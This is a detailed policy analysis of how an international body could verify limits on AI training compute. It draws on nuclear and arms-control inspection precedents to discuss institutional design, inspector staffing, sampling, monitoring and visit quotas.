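Which functions a body should combine also depends on its members. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is the more likely outcome. Such an agency could harmonise rules among allies, but its mix of functions would suit an easier job, because it would not be verifying activity in China, the country its members worry about most.

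The wider literature gives little help in choosing between these designs. *International AI Institutions*, an Institute for Law & AI review of proposals up to about 2023, sorts 49 proposed organisations into seven models, such as scientific panels, regulators, enforcers of restrictions and distributors of benefits. It suggests that some could be combined, for example a regulator with a verification body, or export controls with control over access. But it leaves to further research which functions are compatible, and finds most proposals vague about the features an institution would need.

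Trager and colleagues propose an international body that certifies whole jurisdictions and leaves most inspection to the states, each of which regulates its own companies. They expect this to put fewer industrial secrets at risk. The plan would probably work well against a careless company in a country with an honest regulator, but it would do much less against a government that cheats, because that government would also be supervising the checks. An agreement between rivals therefore needs to give the international body or the other parties their own access to the sites.

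### What inspectors gain from the other functions

Technology security and inspection need the same register of chips. Suppose trade records show a state buying 30,000 chips, and the state declares 26,000 at two sites. Inspectors visit both sites and count 26,000, as declared. Only someone who also has the trade records can see that 4,000 chips are unaccounted for. They may have broken, been resold, or be in a third, undeclared building. Belfield thinks reports from as few as six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register.

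Inspectors can share a register without controlling the trade in chips. The MIRI draft would give them that control by requiring its technical body to approve each planned transfer of AI chips, with at least 14 days' notice, even between two sites in the same country. The register would then always be up to date, and inspectors could watch the chips move. But an American company would need an international body's consent to send chips from Texas to Ohio, and the inspectorate would become a trade authority with a backlog of applications to process. A duty to report transfers would give inspectors most of the same information, but it would not stop a suspicious transfer before it happened, so states would need to keep that power and use it promptly.

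Setting thresholds depends even more directly on threat analysis. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. On their assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned 10^24. The limit's safety depends on that wait being too long for most people, and the wait would shorten if training became more efficient. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would match what 10^24 achieves today, and the same 16 chips could finish it in 81 days.

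Somebody would have to notice this, lower the limit, and then send inspectors to the sites the new limit covered. If the analysts, standard-setters and inspectors belonged to three organisations, each could spend months waiting for the others. The MIRI draft restricts research on better algorithms to slow the trend itself. It also lets the technical body's director change thresholds temporarily in an emergency, which is only useful if the director has analysts who can recognise an emergency.

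Inspectors can also improve the rules and tools they work with. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA issues guidelines for designing nuclear plants so that inspectors can check them more easily and at lower cost. A data centre builder could likewise include a meter for each hall's power supply in the original design, when adding one is cheap. Inspectors can help write such guidelines because they know which missing meters have caused them the most trouble. They should also help test new tools, but the team that develops a tool, such as a tamper-proof camera, should not certify it. Outsiders should try to break each tool before a treaty relies on it.

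A simpler reason to combine the technical functions is that qualified people are scarce. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. Only some of them would consider public service, and several small organisations would compete for the same few dozen people. A single body could move engineers between research and inspection, much as the On-Site Inspection Agency used its linguists for both inspecting and escorting.

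For national offices, experience of inspecting helps with hosting inspections, and vice versa. An official who has inspected foreign data centres knows what a visiting team will ask to see and can prepare for it. Reciprocity also restrains excessive demands, because a state must be ready to accept at home whatever it insists on abroad. But an office anxious about its own companies' secrets might ask for less access abroad than it needs, and its rival might readily agree.

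### Conflicts of interest

The clearest conflict is between promoting a technology and policing it. Belfield's agency might, for example, help a member obtain 20,000 chips for medical research, only for its inspectors to find a year later that they cannot explain what 3,000 of them were used for. Reporting this would embarrass colleagues who vouched for the project and might upset a government whose support the agency needs. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict within one country, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to different agencies.

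The IAEA is a substantial counterexample. It has had both tasks since 1957, with its inspectors in a separate Department of Safeguards, and Belfield reports that most assessments consider it remarkably successful. Benefits also give states without a frontier AI industry a reason to accept inspection, but that reason comes from making the benefits conditional on compliance, so a different body could provide them. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, the agency would establish who complies, and exporting states would supply or withhold the chips. His dual mandate could probably be split the same way without losing much. *International AI Institutions* adds a separate worry from Ho and colleagues, that an organisation for spreading access to advanced AI could accidentally spread dangerous capabilities.

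Intelligence gathering is harder to separate from inspection, because inspectors need leads to find undeclared sites. But hosts may come to see the inspectors as spies, as happened to the UN commission in Iraq. Scher and colleagues sensibly propose that states pass leads to the technical body's information division, rather than having the body run its own intelligence service. They note that such a service would be unprecedented, and that states have enough reason to watch each other anyway.

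The draft is much less careful about information flowing the other way, from the technical body to states. It obliges the body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Both countries would use this in their own verification, which builds on their intelligence services. Japan, for example, would have to assume that whatever inspectors learned in a Japanese data centre would reach Beijing and Washington. The draft also promises to protect commercial and state secrets, but it is difficult to see how the body could keep that promise to third countries.

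Scher and colleagues' reason is that they expect neither power to trust a finding it could not check for itself, and a treaty that the two leading AI states won't sign is of little use. The disagreement is about whose confidence the body most needs. Full disclosure to both sides can work in a treaty between two powers, because each gives up about as much information as it gets. In a treaty with a hundred members, most would give up information and receive none. A narrower rule might let the two powers see the raw evidence about each other, but only findings about everyone else.

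If the office that inspects operators also judges their compliance, nobody has a duty to check its assumptions. For example, if inspectors assume too high a utilisation, an honest operator's chip-hours can look unexplained. A separate panel could ask the inspectors to defend their figure and hear from the operator's engineers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the scientific panels in the Institute for Law & AI's review, follows a similar principle by reporting evidence without prescribing policy.

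This separation causes delays, and time is short when a training run can finish in a month. An inspectorate could save some time by reporting facts as it finds them, before it has settled on an explanation. Governments could then question the suspected state or send more inspectors while the formal judgement was pending.

Enforcement would put the inspectors under still more pressure. If a visiting engineer could have a company's chips switched off, its staff would have good reason to say as little as possible. The MIRI draft keeps sanctions with the Executive Council but gives inspectors power over work in progress. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval for each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and either could refuse. The technical body could order a pause if the model looked dangerous.

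Requiring approval in advance can stop a forbidden run before it starts. But it also makes inspectors partly responsible for the runs they approve, so they may be reluctant to report later that a run should never have started. A Chinese inspector could also delay an American company's product for commercial reasons, or an American inspector could delay a Chinese company's. If a treaty requires approvals, the people who issue them should probably not be the ones who check afterwards what the chips did.

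### Join, link or separate

A body doesn't need all its functions on the first day. *International AI Institutions* notes that the IAEA took four years to adopt its first safeguards document and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Belfield also puts trial inspections last, after years of joint testing and common standards. The MIRI draft, by contrast, gives states 120 days to find their larger clusters of AI chips and move them into declared sites, with the technical body coordinating. The On-Site Inspection Agency took about five and a half months from Reagan's order to its first inspection, and it had only two main jobs and a list of sites to visit. A new body with seven divisions would be unlikely to be faster.

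The table shows how these arguments apply to an international body that verifies training compute between states that distrust each other. "Join" means the inspectors' own organisation does the work. "Link" means others do it, and they and the inspectors must exchange information. "Separate" means others do it and receive the inspectors' findings, but have no say in the inspectors' work. The verdicts are inferences from the precedents and proposals above. The verdict on benefits is the least certain, because the IAEA has managed to combine benefits with inspection.

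| Function | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Join | This is the body's central task, and most other functions rely on its results. |
| Research on verification tools | Join | Inspectors find out first which tools fail. Outsiders should test each tool before use. |
| Threat analysis | Join | Inspectors need to know the likely routes for cheating. States keep their intelligence services and pass on leads. |
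| Standard-setting: technical rules | Join | Inspectors know what they can measure, and the rules must keep up with the hardware. |
| Standard-setting: thresholds | Link | Analysts can say what a breach would allow, but how much risk to accept is a choice for governments. |
| Technology security in trade | Link | Export officials and inspectors need the same chip register. States can license the trade themselves. |
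| Technology security during inspections | Join | The body must protect whatever its own inspectors learn. |
| Hosting and escorting | Separate | Only the host can guard its secrets against the inspectors. A national office should do it. |
| Judging compliance | Separate | Someone other than the inspectors should test their evidence and assumptions. |
| Enforcement | Separate | Sites will cooperate less with inspectors who can punish them. |
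| Sharing benefits | Separate | Inspectors should have no stake in the success of the projects they check. |

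## Who should the inspectors work for?

Inspection is the body's central task, but the inspectors need not be its employees. Inspectors under past treaties have been national officials, international civil servants or, in one South American case, a mixture of the two.

### Three models

Andersson Sundén and colleagues distinguish three models. In party-on-party inspection, each treaty member sends its own officials to inspect the others, as the United States did through its On-Site Inspection Agency under the INF Treaty. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left its gate. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

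The members can instead use an institutional inspectorate, whose staff answer to an international body and not to a government. They can create an organisation to hire the inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW, which has about 100. Or they can delegate the work to an existing organisation, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did with the IAEA, founded eleven years earlier.

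A treaty can also do without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and its members deal with suspicions through consultation. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while a member, until defectors exposed the programme, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

Inspectors employed by an international body aren't necessarily independent. In the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would jointly appoint the head of the technical body, could recall that person, and would fund the regular budget. A third country might reasonably suspect that the staff worked for the two powers.

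### The Brazilian-Argentine hybrid

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has verified since the early 1990s that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, both on behalf of the joint agency. The news agency IPS reported 58 visits by Brazilians and 60 by Argentines for 2009.

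Argentina and Brazil each supply ABACC with about 50 inspectors, who are not permanent staff (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024, *Three Decades of ABACC*). They have regular jobs at nuclear facilities and join ABACC's staff only for the length of a mission (Dunlap, 2022, *ABACC to the future*). One of ABACC's directors told Dunlap that the inspectors therefore know the facilities in technical detail, which IAEA inspectors may not. The two countries split ABACC's cost of about $5 million a year equally. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse samples from Brazil, and vice versa.

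The inspectors evaluate their results first, and ABACC's permanent technical staff then evaluate them again. If a discrepancy remains, ABACC can report an anomaly to a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians. The IAEA provides an outside check under an agreement with both countries and ABACC. It takes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions, although the two agencies work jointly where they can.

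In 2023 ABACC carried out about 167 inspections and visits at 76 facilities. This work took 874 inspector-days, including travel and preparation, which is fewer than nine days for each inspector on the list. That helps explain how the inspectors can keep other jobs.

ABACC is still active and trained ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026 (ABACC 2026). But it verifies two countries that had already chosen to cooperate, and whose engineers had met every month since the mid-1980s to work out a common accounting system. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that a similar agency would catch a determined cheat. The two directors Dunlap interviewed in 2014 disagreed about whether other regions could copy ABACC. The Brazilian thought parts of it could work even in the Middle East, but the Argentine was doubtful because in South America engineers had come to trust each other before politicians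 did.

### What past treaties provide for

In April 2026 Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held a two-day online research sprint. More than 20 teams took part, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. Two teams studied who does the inspecting. Both used the centre's list of 99 "verified compliance mechanisms" from 1959 to 2015, which are treaty arrangements for checking that members keep an obligation. One treaty can contain several. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the mechanisms come from 33 treaties, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, say 31. Neither team explains the difference.

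In bilateral agreements, the parties' own officials inspect the other side under 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%). In multilateral agreements, national officials do the inspecting under a narrow majority of the 38 mechanisms (53%). A body created by the treaty does it under 26%, and an existing outside body under 21%.

The pattern is different for challenge verification, in which inspectors follow up a specific suspicion. Institutional bodies account for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. If each of the 13 is a separate mechanism, about 43% of institutional mechanisms provide for a challenge, compared with 5% of party-on-party ones. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries. That is plausible, but 13 cases is a small sample. The United States and the Soviet Union may also have needed fewer challenges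 because their treaties protected each side's right to watch the other by satellite.

A third team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, found the most intensive verification in bilateral treaties. *Trust but Quantify* scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for intensity, using measures such as the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The top three are all treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7). The team attributes this to symmetry, since each side had the same reason and ability to demand access. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a multilateral agreement that relied on IAEA inspectors, came fourth with 48.8. Institutional inspectors can therefore have strong powers too, at least when several major governments press one country to accept them.

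All of this describes how governments wrote their treaties. None of the three teams measured which kind of inspector detects cheating best, and a mechanism that nobody used counts as much as one that exposed a violation. The teams also did their work in a couple of days from the same database, so their agreement on a point is not independent confirmation.

### Why each model spread

The choice between national inspectors and a single organisation depends largely on the number of members. If every member inspects every other, a treaty with two members has two inspecting relationships, one with 20 has 380, and one with 100 has 9,900. A single organisation would need only 100. Even if only 15 of the 100 have big data centres, there would be 1,485 relationships instead of 15 if every other member wants to check each of them. States can reduce the number by sharing results with allies, and the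 treaty on conventional forces in Europe managed with national inspectors. But a country with no AI engineers of its own would have no qualified inspectors to send.

The value of a finding depends on who has to believe it. Washington would probably trust American inspectors most to determine whether China had hidden a training run, but most other governments would treat their report as an accusation by China's rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect a neutral secretariat's findings to be harder to dismiss as political. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage, who supports creating such an agency, similarly argues that it would need a highly international staff.

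Secrets can leak under any of these models, but the risks differ. When the parties inspect each other, a competitor's officials enter the host's sites, but the host can respond to misconduct by restricting their access. An international institution can dismiss an inspector who leaks, but its staff come from many countries, so the host has more governments to worry about. ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, exposes each country's plants to inspectors from only one other country, in addition to those from the IAEA.

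National officials can also start quickly, because they already have an employer, security clearances and a budget. The On-Site Inspection Agency needed less than six months to start. Argentina and Brazil signed their agreement in July 1991, and ABACC carried out its first inspections by the end of 1992, according to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*. The agreement that brought in the IAEA took effect only in March 1994. A participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Designing and Implementing Bilateral Inspections in Argentina and Brazil* thought the delay was useful because it gave ABACC time to get started. An existing organisation already has offices and lawyers, but its members would still have to agree on a new mandate, and its inspectors would have to learn a new technology.

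### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Most public debate about an institutional inspectorate has been about copying the IAEA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both proposed a similar agency for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) note these proposals and argue against the idea in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

Many critics object that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), reject the nuclear analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material but doubts that the IAEA model suits AI. Koonin (2026) thinks that governments can regulate AI use within their own countries,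 but that verifying frontier development worldwide is a different kind of problem from verifying earlier dual-use technologies.

Belfield replies that training is a physical process, even though the finished model is intangible. By his count, each dual-use item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This is a good argument that chips can be tracked, but a much weaker one that inspectors can find out what the chips computed.

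Another objection is that governments don't agree on the danger. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the atomic bombings of 1945 had made the nuclear threat obvious before the IAEA existed, whereas experts still dispute whether and when AI will threaten global security. Belfield expects testing by government AI safety institutes to supply the missing evidence. The tests might do so, but their results can be ambiguous, and a government that is winning the AI race has a reason to interpret them as reassuring.

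In Wasil's cases of Iran and Syria, inspectors established the facts, and what followed depended on the major powers. This suggests a more limited criticism than that of some critics, who think the IAEA itself has failed. After whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, IAEA inspectors investigated and found a violation. Sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 deal, which the United States left in 2018. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the UN Security Council. Brundage observed in June 2025 that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet bombs were falling on the country. Iran also shows a limit of inspections, since the first lead came from whistleblowers.

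The forum post *Who watches the watchers* warns that an "IAEA for AI" could repeat the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which put the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons and largely spared those that had them. India rejected that treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. The post also codes 128 agreements from the Uppsala database and finds that powers to monitor and duties to comply tend to grow together, while the right to contest a finding lags behind. Broader treaties gave members more consultation but had weaker inspection.

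The burden would probably fall differently under a compute threshold. The largest training runs take place in the United States and China, so those countries would receive many of the inspections unless they exempted themselves. The objection about control is harder to answer, because in the MIRI draft the two countries could each veto the technical body's decisions, while other members could do so only if those two admitted them to the council.

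*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) takes no side in this dispute. Krawec thinks people often dismiss the idea by judging whole organisations, without looking at what the IAEA does. She therefore compares 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible AI equivalents, and rates each by technical difficulty, the cooperation it needs, who would support it and how soon it could start.

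She describes three of them in detail. The first is the IAEA's database of public information, which collects news, scientific papers and trade announcements. She rates it high because independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies medium, and a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre low, because the inventory needs a central body with the power to demand it.

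Comparing tools helps show what could start now, but an inspectorate is still needed. Krawec rates the chip inventory as least feasible, yet compute accounting depends on it most, because inspectors can't reconcile chip-hours without knowing how many chips a site has. She suggests starting with an international research initiative on verification, perhaps within the OECD's existing AI partnership, rather than a new treaty body.

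### Three cases

For an agreement between the United States and China alone, party-on-party inspection is the natural choice, because there is only one pair of countries and each government mainly needs to convince itself that the other is complying. The two sides don't need equal numbers of sites, as the INF Treaty showed. A small joint secretariat like ABACC's would help by keeping one set of records and having a second group review the inspectors' conclusions.

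Two features of ABACC would not carry over. One is its use of part-time inspectors, who also hold other jobs. ABACC spends about 11.5 inspector-days a year on each facility, or roughly one day a month, too seldom to be sure of catching a 29-day training run. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips at first. If the agreement covered 20 sites in each country and kept two inspectors on duty at each site every day, it would need 29,200 inspector-days a year, 33 times ABACC's total. At 220 working days each, that is about 130 full-time inspectors, not many more than the OPCW has. Reliable remote monitoring would reduce the number.

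Recruiting inspectors from the facilities themselves would also be risky. An American engineer who spent two weeks inspecting a Chinese developer's data centre and then returned to a competing American company would bring back valuable knowledge, even without copying any files. The two governments would have to recruit inspectors elsewhere, for example from public laboratories, or bar them from working in the industry for a time afterwards.

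A wider treaty needs an institutional inspectorate, because most members could neither inspect the major AI powers themselves nor rely on one of those powers to report on the other. This inspectorate could work alongside the American and Chinese inspectors, as the IAEA does with ABACC, and make its own measurements in both countries while they continued to inspect each other. It could also leave routine visits to national regulators and check how well those regulators work, as Trager and colleagues propose. Belfield wants the agency to monitor companies and data centres directly, and regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

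When a government checks companies at home, the main choice is between its own officials and private auditors. Belfield would start with regular reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, then move on to inspections by regulators. Scher and Thiergart point out that many of the technical methods would be the same as for a treaty. A draft bill that the US House of Representatives released in June 2026 would instead have large frontier developers hire independent organisations to audit them twice a year, according to *The Inspector*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai. The post objects that anyone skilled enough to audit a frontier model could also build one. That objection is fair for judging what a model can do, but it matters less for counting chips and reading power meters. Whatever the audit covers, an auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to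 be lenient, so a regulator should choose the auditor even if the company pays.

The two Uppsala teams that studied inspectors disagree about where to begin. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation and reject adding AI to the IAEA's work. They would model it on the OPCW, especially in how it deals with industry, and base its technical system on the CTBTO's. A worldwide network would monitor sources such as power-grid data, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit sites routinely, when a member asked, or when something looked wrong. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing their own AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for the long term.

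Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues ask what a multilateral treaty would need if states had already agreed to one, while Chennery and colleagues ask what to do before then. Neither recommendation follows directly from the data. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms use national inspectors, so past practice does not show that a treaty requires a new organisation. Chennery and colleagues describe a government's oversight of a laboratory as "bilateral", but the bilateral treaties in the data are between states that can inspect each other, whereas a company has no right to inspect its regulator.

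Starting with domestic inspections is still sensible, because it requires no treaty and gives officials practice in real data centres, but it would not reassure a rival on its own. Argentina and Brazil kept their national nuclear authorities when they created ABACC, and their agreement sets strict requirements for those authorities and plant operators. American and Chinese regulators could prepare for a similar arrangement by agreeing on a common format for chip-hour records while each inspected only its own companies.

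## How would an inspection run, step by step?

A common record format would give inspectors something to check, but they also need a procedure that both sides have accepted in advance. This section uses the data centre from the earlier examples, which has 100,000 chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers and is covered by a treaty that forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Nobody is known to have run a treaty inspection at a site like this. Most of the steps have precedents in nuclear, missile and chemical inspections, but the figures for the data centre are illustrative.

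### Declaration

On 1 June 1988, a month before the first INF inspectors travelled, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged updated lists of everything the treaty covered. Harahan reports that the Soviet list had 5,439 items and the American one 2,332. The lists gave each site's coordinates to the second of arc, the number of missiles and launchers there, and the size and weight of each type. A diagram showed the boundary within which inspectors could move.

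The data centre's declaration would include a similar diagram, the serial number of every chip and server, the power and network connections, and the jobs planned for the coming months. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent for the serial numbers, since it gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier.

The parties would have to choose how quickly an operator must report changes. The United States and Russia exchanged 1,800 notifications in New START's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, including one each time a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. If the data centre replaced 1% of its servers each month, it alone would produce 1,500 notices a year, so software would have to send and check them. A serial number that appears at two sites, or a chip that the manufacturer sold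 to somebody else, might reveal a false declaration.

### Checking the design

States that accept IAEA safeguards have to give the agency the designs of their nuclear plants, and inspectors compare them with the actual buildings. Under the INF Treaty, the United States went further and modified a site for inspection. At a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, it put a double fence two miles long around the part that Soviet inspectors would monitor, and built a single road that all vehicles large enough to carry a missile stage had to use.

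In a data centre, inspectors would trace power feeds and network cables. A server with eight H200 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 12,500 of them would draw up to about 125 megawatts before cooling. If the site's connection can supply 250 megawatts, the operator would need to explain why. The operator would also need to explain any fast cable to another data centre, because the two sites could share a training run. A cable, generator or room missing from the plans would be a sign of failure at this stage.

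The main choice is whether to restrict how the building can be used. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by two leaders of MIRI, would let an international agency limit the speed of links between chips. Slow links make large-scale training impractical but still allow the chips to run finished models. The limit would make inspection easier, but the operator could no longer use the building for training that the treaty permits.

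### The baseline count

The INF Treaty gave each side 60 days, from 1 July to 29 August 1988, to visit all the other side's declared sites and check its lists. The treaty's inspection protocol limited each team to ten people, at least two of whom had to speak the inspected side's language.

For the first American visit, for example, the United States gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was flying to Moscow, but did not name the site. The team leader waited the required four hours after landing and then named a missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. The Soviet escorts had nine hours to get the team there. The base commander briefed the team for about an hour, using a diagram that showed where each item was. The team could stay for 24 hours, or up to 32 if the escorts agreed, but finished in about eight.

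The short gap between naming the site and arriving there left little time to hide a missile, but a data centre operator could still end a forbidden job in seconds. Surprise is therefore more useful for checking a data centre's hardware than for catching a forbidden job while it is running.

INF Treaty inspectors could only enter spaces large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. A similar rule for data centres could limit inspectors to rooms with enough power and cooling for a cluster, which would keep them out of most offices. But it would miss chips in storage, since a few hundred unpowered servers fit in an ordinary warehouse.

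### How many servers to open

Inspectors can scan 12,500 labels fairly quickly, but a correct label does not prove that the right chips are inside or that nobody has tampered with the power meter. They have to open servers to check this, and they don't have time to open them all.

Suppose the site has N servers, of which d have been altered, and the inspectors open n at random. Each altered server has a probability of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The probability that all d escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. If the parties accept a probability β of missing every altered server, they can set the two equal and solve for n:

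n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses the same formula to decide how many nuclear items to measure. It slightly overstates the sample, because inspectors never open the same server twice. With 12,500 servers, 125 of them altered, and a β of 5%:

n ≈ 12,500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/125)) = 12,500 × 0.02368 ≈ 296

The answer depends heavily on how many altered servers the inspectors want to be able to detect. The table keeps β at 5%. Its last column shows how long the altered servers alone would take to do a 10^26 run at 40% utilisation.

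| Altered servers | Chips in them | Servers to open | Time for a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11,875 | 990 years |
| 12 | 96 | 2,762 | 83 years |
| 125 | 1,000 | 296 | 7.9 years |
| 625 | 5,000 | 60 | 19 months |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 30 | 290 days |

Small alterations are hard to find, but under this threshold they matter little unless the state repeats them at many sites. They matter more under a stricter threshold, such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft treaty, where 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 29 days. The parties should therefore base d on the threshold, not on what is convenient to inspect.

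The formula holds only if the choice is random and every check of an altered server detects the alteration. If checks detect only half of the altered servers, the inspectors have to open twice as many servers, or 592. The operator should stop all maintenance before the inspectors draw the sample, and nobody should be able to predict the draw. INF inspectors took similar precautions by posting people at the exits and searching every large vehicle that left during a visit.

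Time also limits how many servers inspectors can check. If two inspectors need an hour to check a server, a team of ten can check 120 in 24 hours of continuous work, with about a 30% chance of missing all 125 altered servers. Checking 296 would take 59 hours, so an AI treaty would need larger teams or longer visits than the INF Treaty allowed.

Finding one altered server wouldn't prove cheating, because a technician may have replaced a part and forgotten to report it. But one altered server in a sample of 296 suggests there are about 42 in the building, and the true number could be anywhere from a handful to 200. The inspectors should be allowed to draw a second sample immediately.

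### Seals and continuous monitoring

After the count, inspectors would seal the racks and install cameras at the doors. A seal shows that somebody has opened a rack but doesn't prevent it. The parties have to decide how the operator can repair a sealed server at night. Either an inspector is always on site, or the operator breaks the seal on camera and keeps the old parts for the next visit.

American inspectors at Votkinsk, a missile factory in Russia, faced a problem similar to telling permitted computing from forbidden training. The factory assembled the SS-25 missile, which the INF Treaty allowed, and had previously assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The inspectors could not enter the factory, but they could patrol its 4.7-kilometre perimeter, measure any railcar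 large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray the missile containers. They could also have eight containers a year opened, and the factory's staff never knew which ones they would choose.

Magna was more like a commercial data centre because it was a private company's working plant, with 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving each week. Soviet inspectors could monitor all departing vehicles, but only had to examine more closely those large enough to carry a missile stage.

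Inspectors have to monitor the work inside the data center, because someone could take a model out over a network or on a portable drive. Watching the gates worked for missiles because a missile is no use until it leaves the factory. The draft on If Anyone Builds It suggests inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips. The agency could also rerun declared jobs at its own facility and compare the results.

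Belfield describes another method, in which auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditors learn nothing about the content of the work, which protects secrets, but they also cannot tell from a late answer whether the job is forbidden or permitted. They would have to compare the late answer with the declared schedule.

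Inspectors may have to start before their equipment works. The Americans began monitoring Votkinsk in July 1988, but their X-ray system did not work until late March 1990. Until then they used visual checks and manual measurements. A meter that records computation has no equally simple substitute. An AI treaty that starts before the meters are ready would need inspectors in the building, or would have to keep some chips switched off.

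A monitoring failure leaves a gap in the record. In 2022 Iran removed IAEA cameras, including some that filmed its production of centrifuge parts, and the agency could no longer account for how many centrifuges Iran had made. A gap in chip-hour records would be at least as hard to repair because, unlike centrifuges, past computation leaves nothing to count. The treaty should specify in advance how to treat hours without a record. The cautious rule is to count them as unexplained, even if the cause was an accidental power cut.

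### Why quarterly visits come too late

Suppose inspectors visited four times a year and had no monitoring in between. The operator could start a 29-day run right after one visit and finish about two months before the next. If the operator did not know the schedule, a visit would fall within the run about 32% of the time.

Surprise visits wouldn't solve this. Inspectors who came on four random days each year would have about a 28% chance of arriving during a given 29-day run. Raising the chance to 95% would take 37 visits a year, or about one every ten days. Even then, inspectors would sometimes first arrive in the last few days of the run, too late to prevent much. And a visit during the run only helps if the inspectors can tell what the chips are doing.

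The IAEA deals with the same problem by setting deadlines for detection. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, because a state could turn the material into bomb components in weeks. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, it allows a year. A compute body could likewise base its deadline on the shortest run the site could complete.

Closing the accounts weekly would be reasonable for the example site. The site supplies 16.8 million chip-hours a week, and a 10^26 run needs about 69 million. If all the chips switched to a forbidden run, the gap would appear after the first week, with about 22 days of the run left. This only works if the meters can detect that the declared jobs have stopped. A smaller run that stayed within the normal error would take much longer to detect.

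### Routine visits and quotas

Even with continuous monitoring, inspectors have to visit sites to test the meters and open servers. Past treaties limited inspections with annual quotas. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The quota could fall because the treaty abolished the missiles. Inspectors under a compute treaty would have to check a growing number of chips, so their quota should probably rise.

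New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites without them. Both countries used all 18 in the first year. By October of the second year, the Americans had carried out 14 and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. A quota of 18 across 20 large data centres would give each centre an average of less than one visit a year.

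A limit on visits to a single site also lets its operator predict when it won't be inspected. The START I treaty allowed ten inspections a year to count the warheads on missiles, with at most two at any one base, according to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. A base that had received both by March could be sure that no more of these inspections would come that year. At a compute site, the remaining ten months would be enough for ten 29-day training runs. If a compute treaty has quotas, it should therefore set them per country rather than per site, and the inspectors should keep some visits for the end of the year.

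A quota is also useless once a host stops admitting inspectors. The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States detected no Russian breach of the central limits, but stated in three consecutive annual reports that it could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no binding replacement, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

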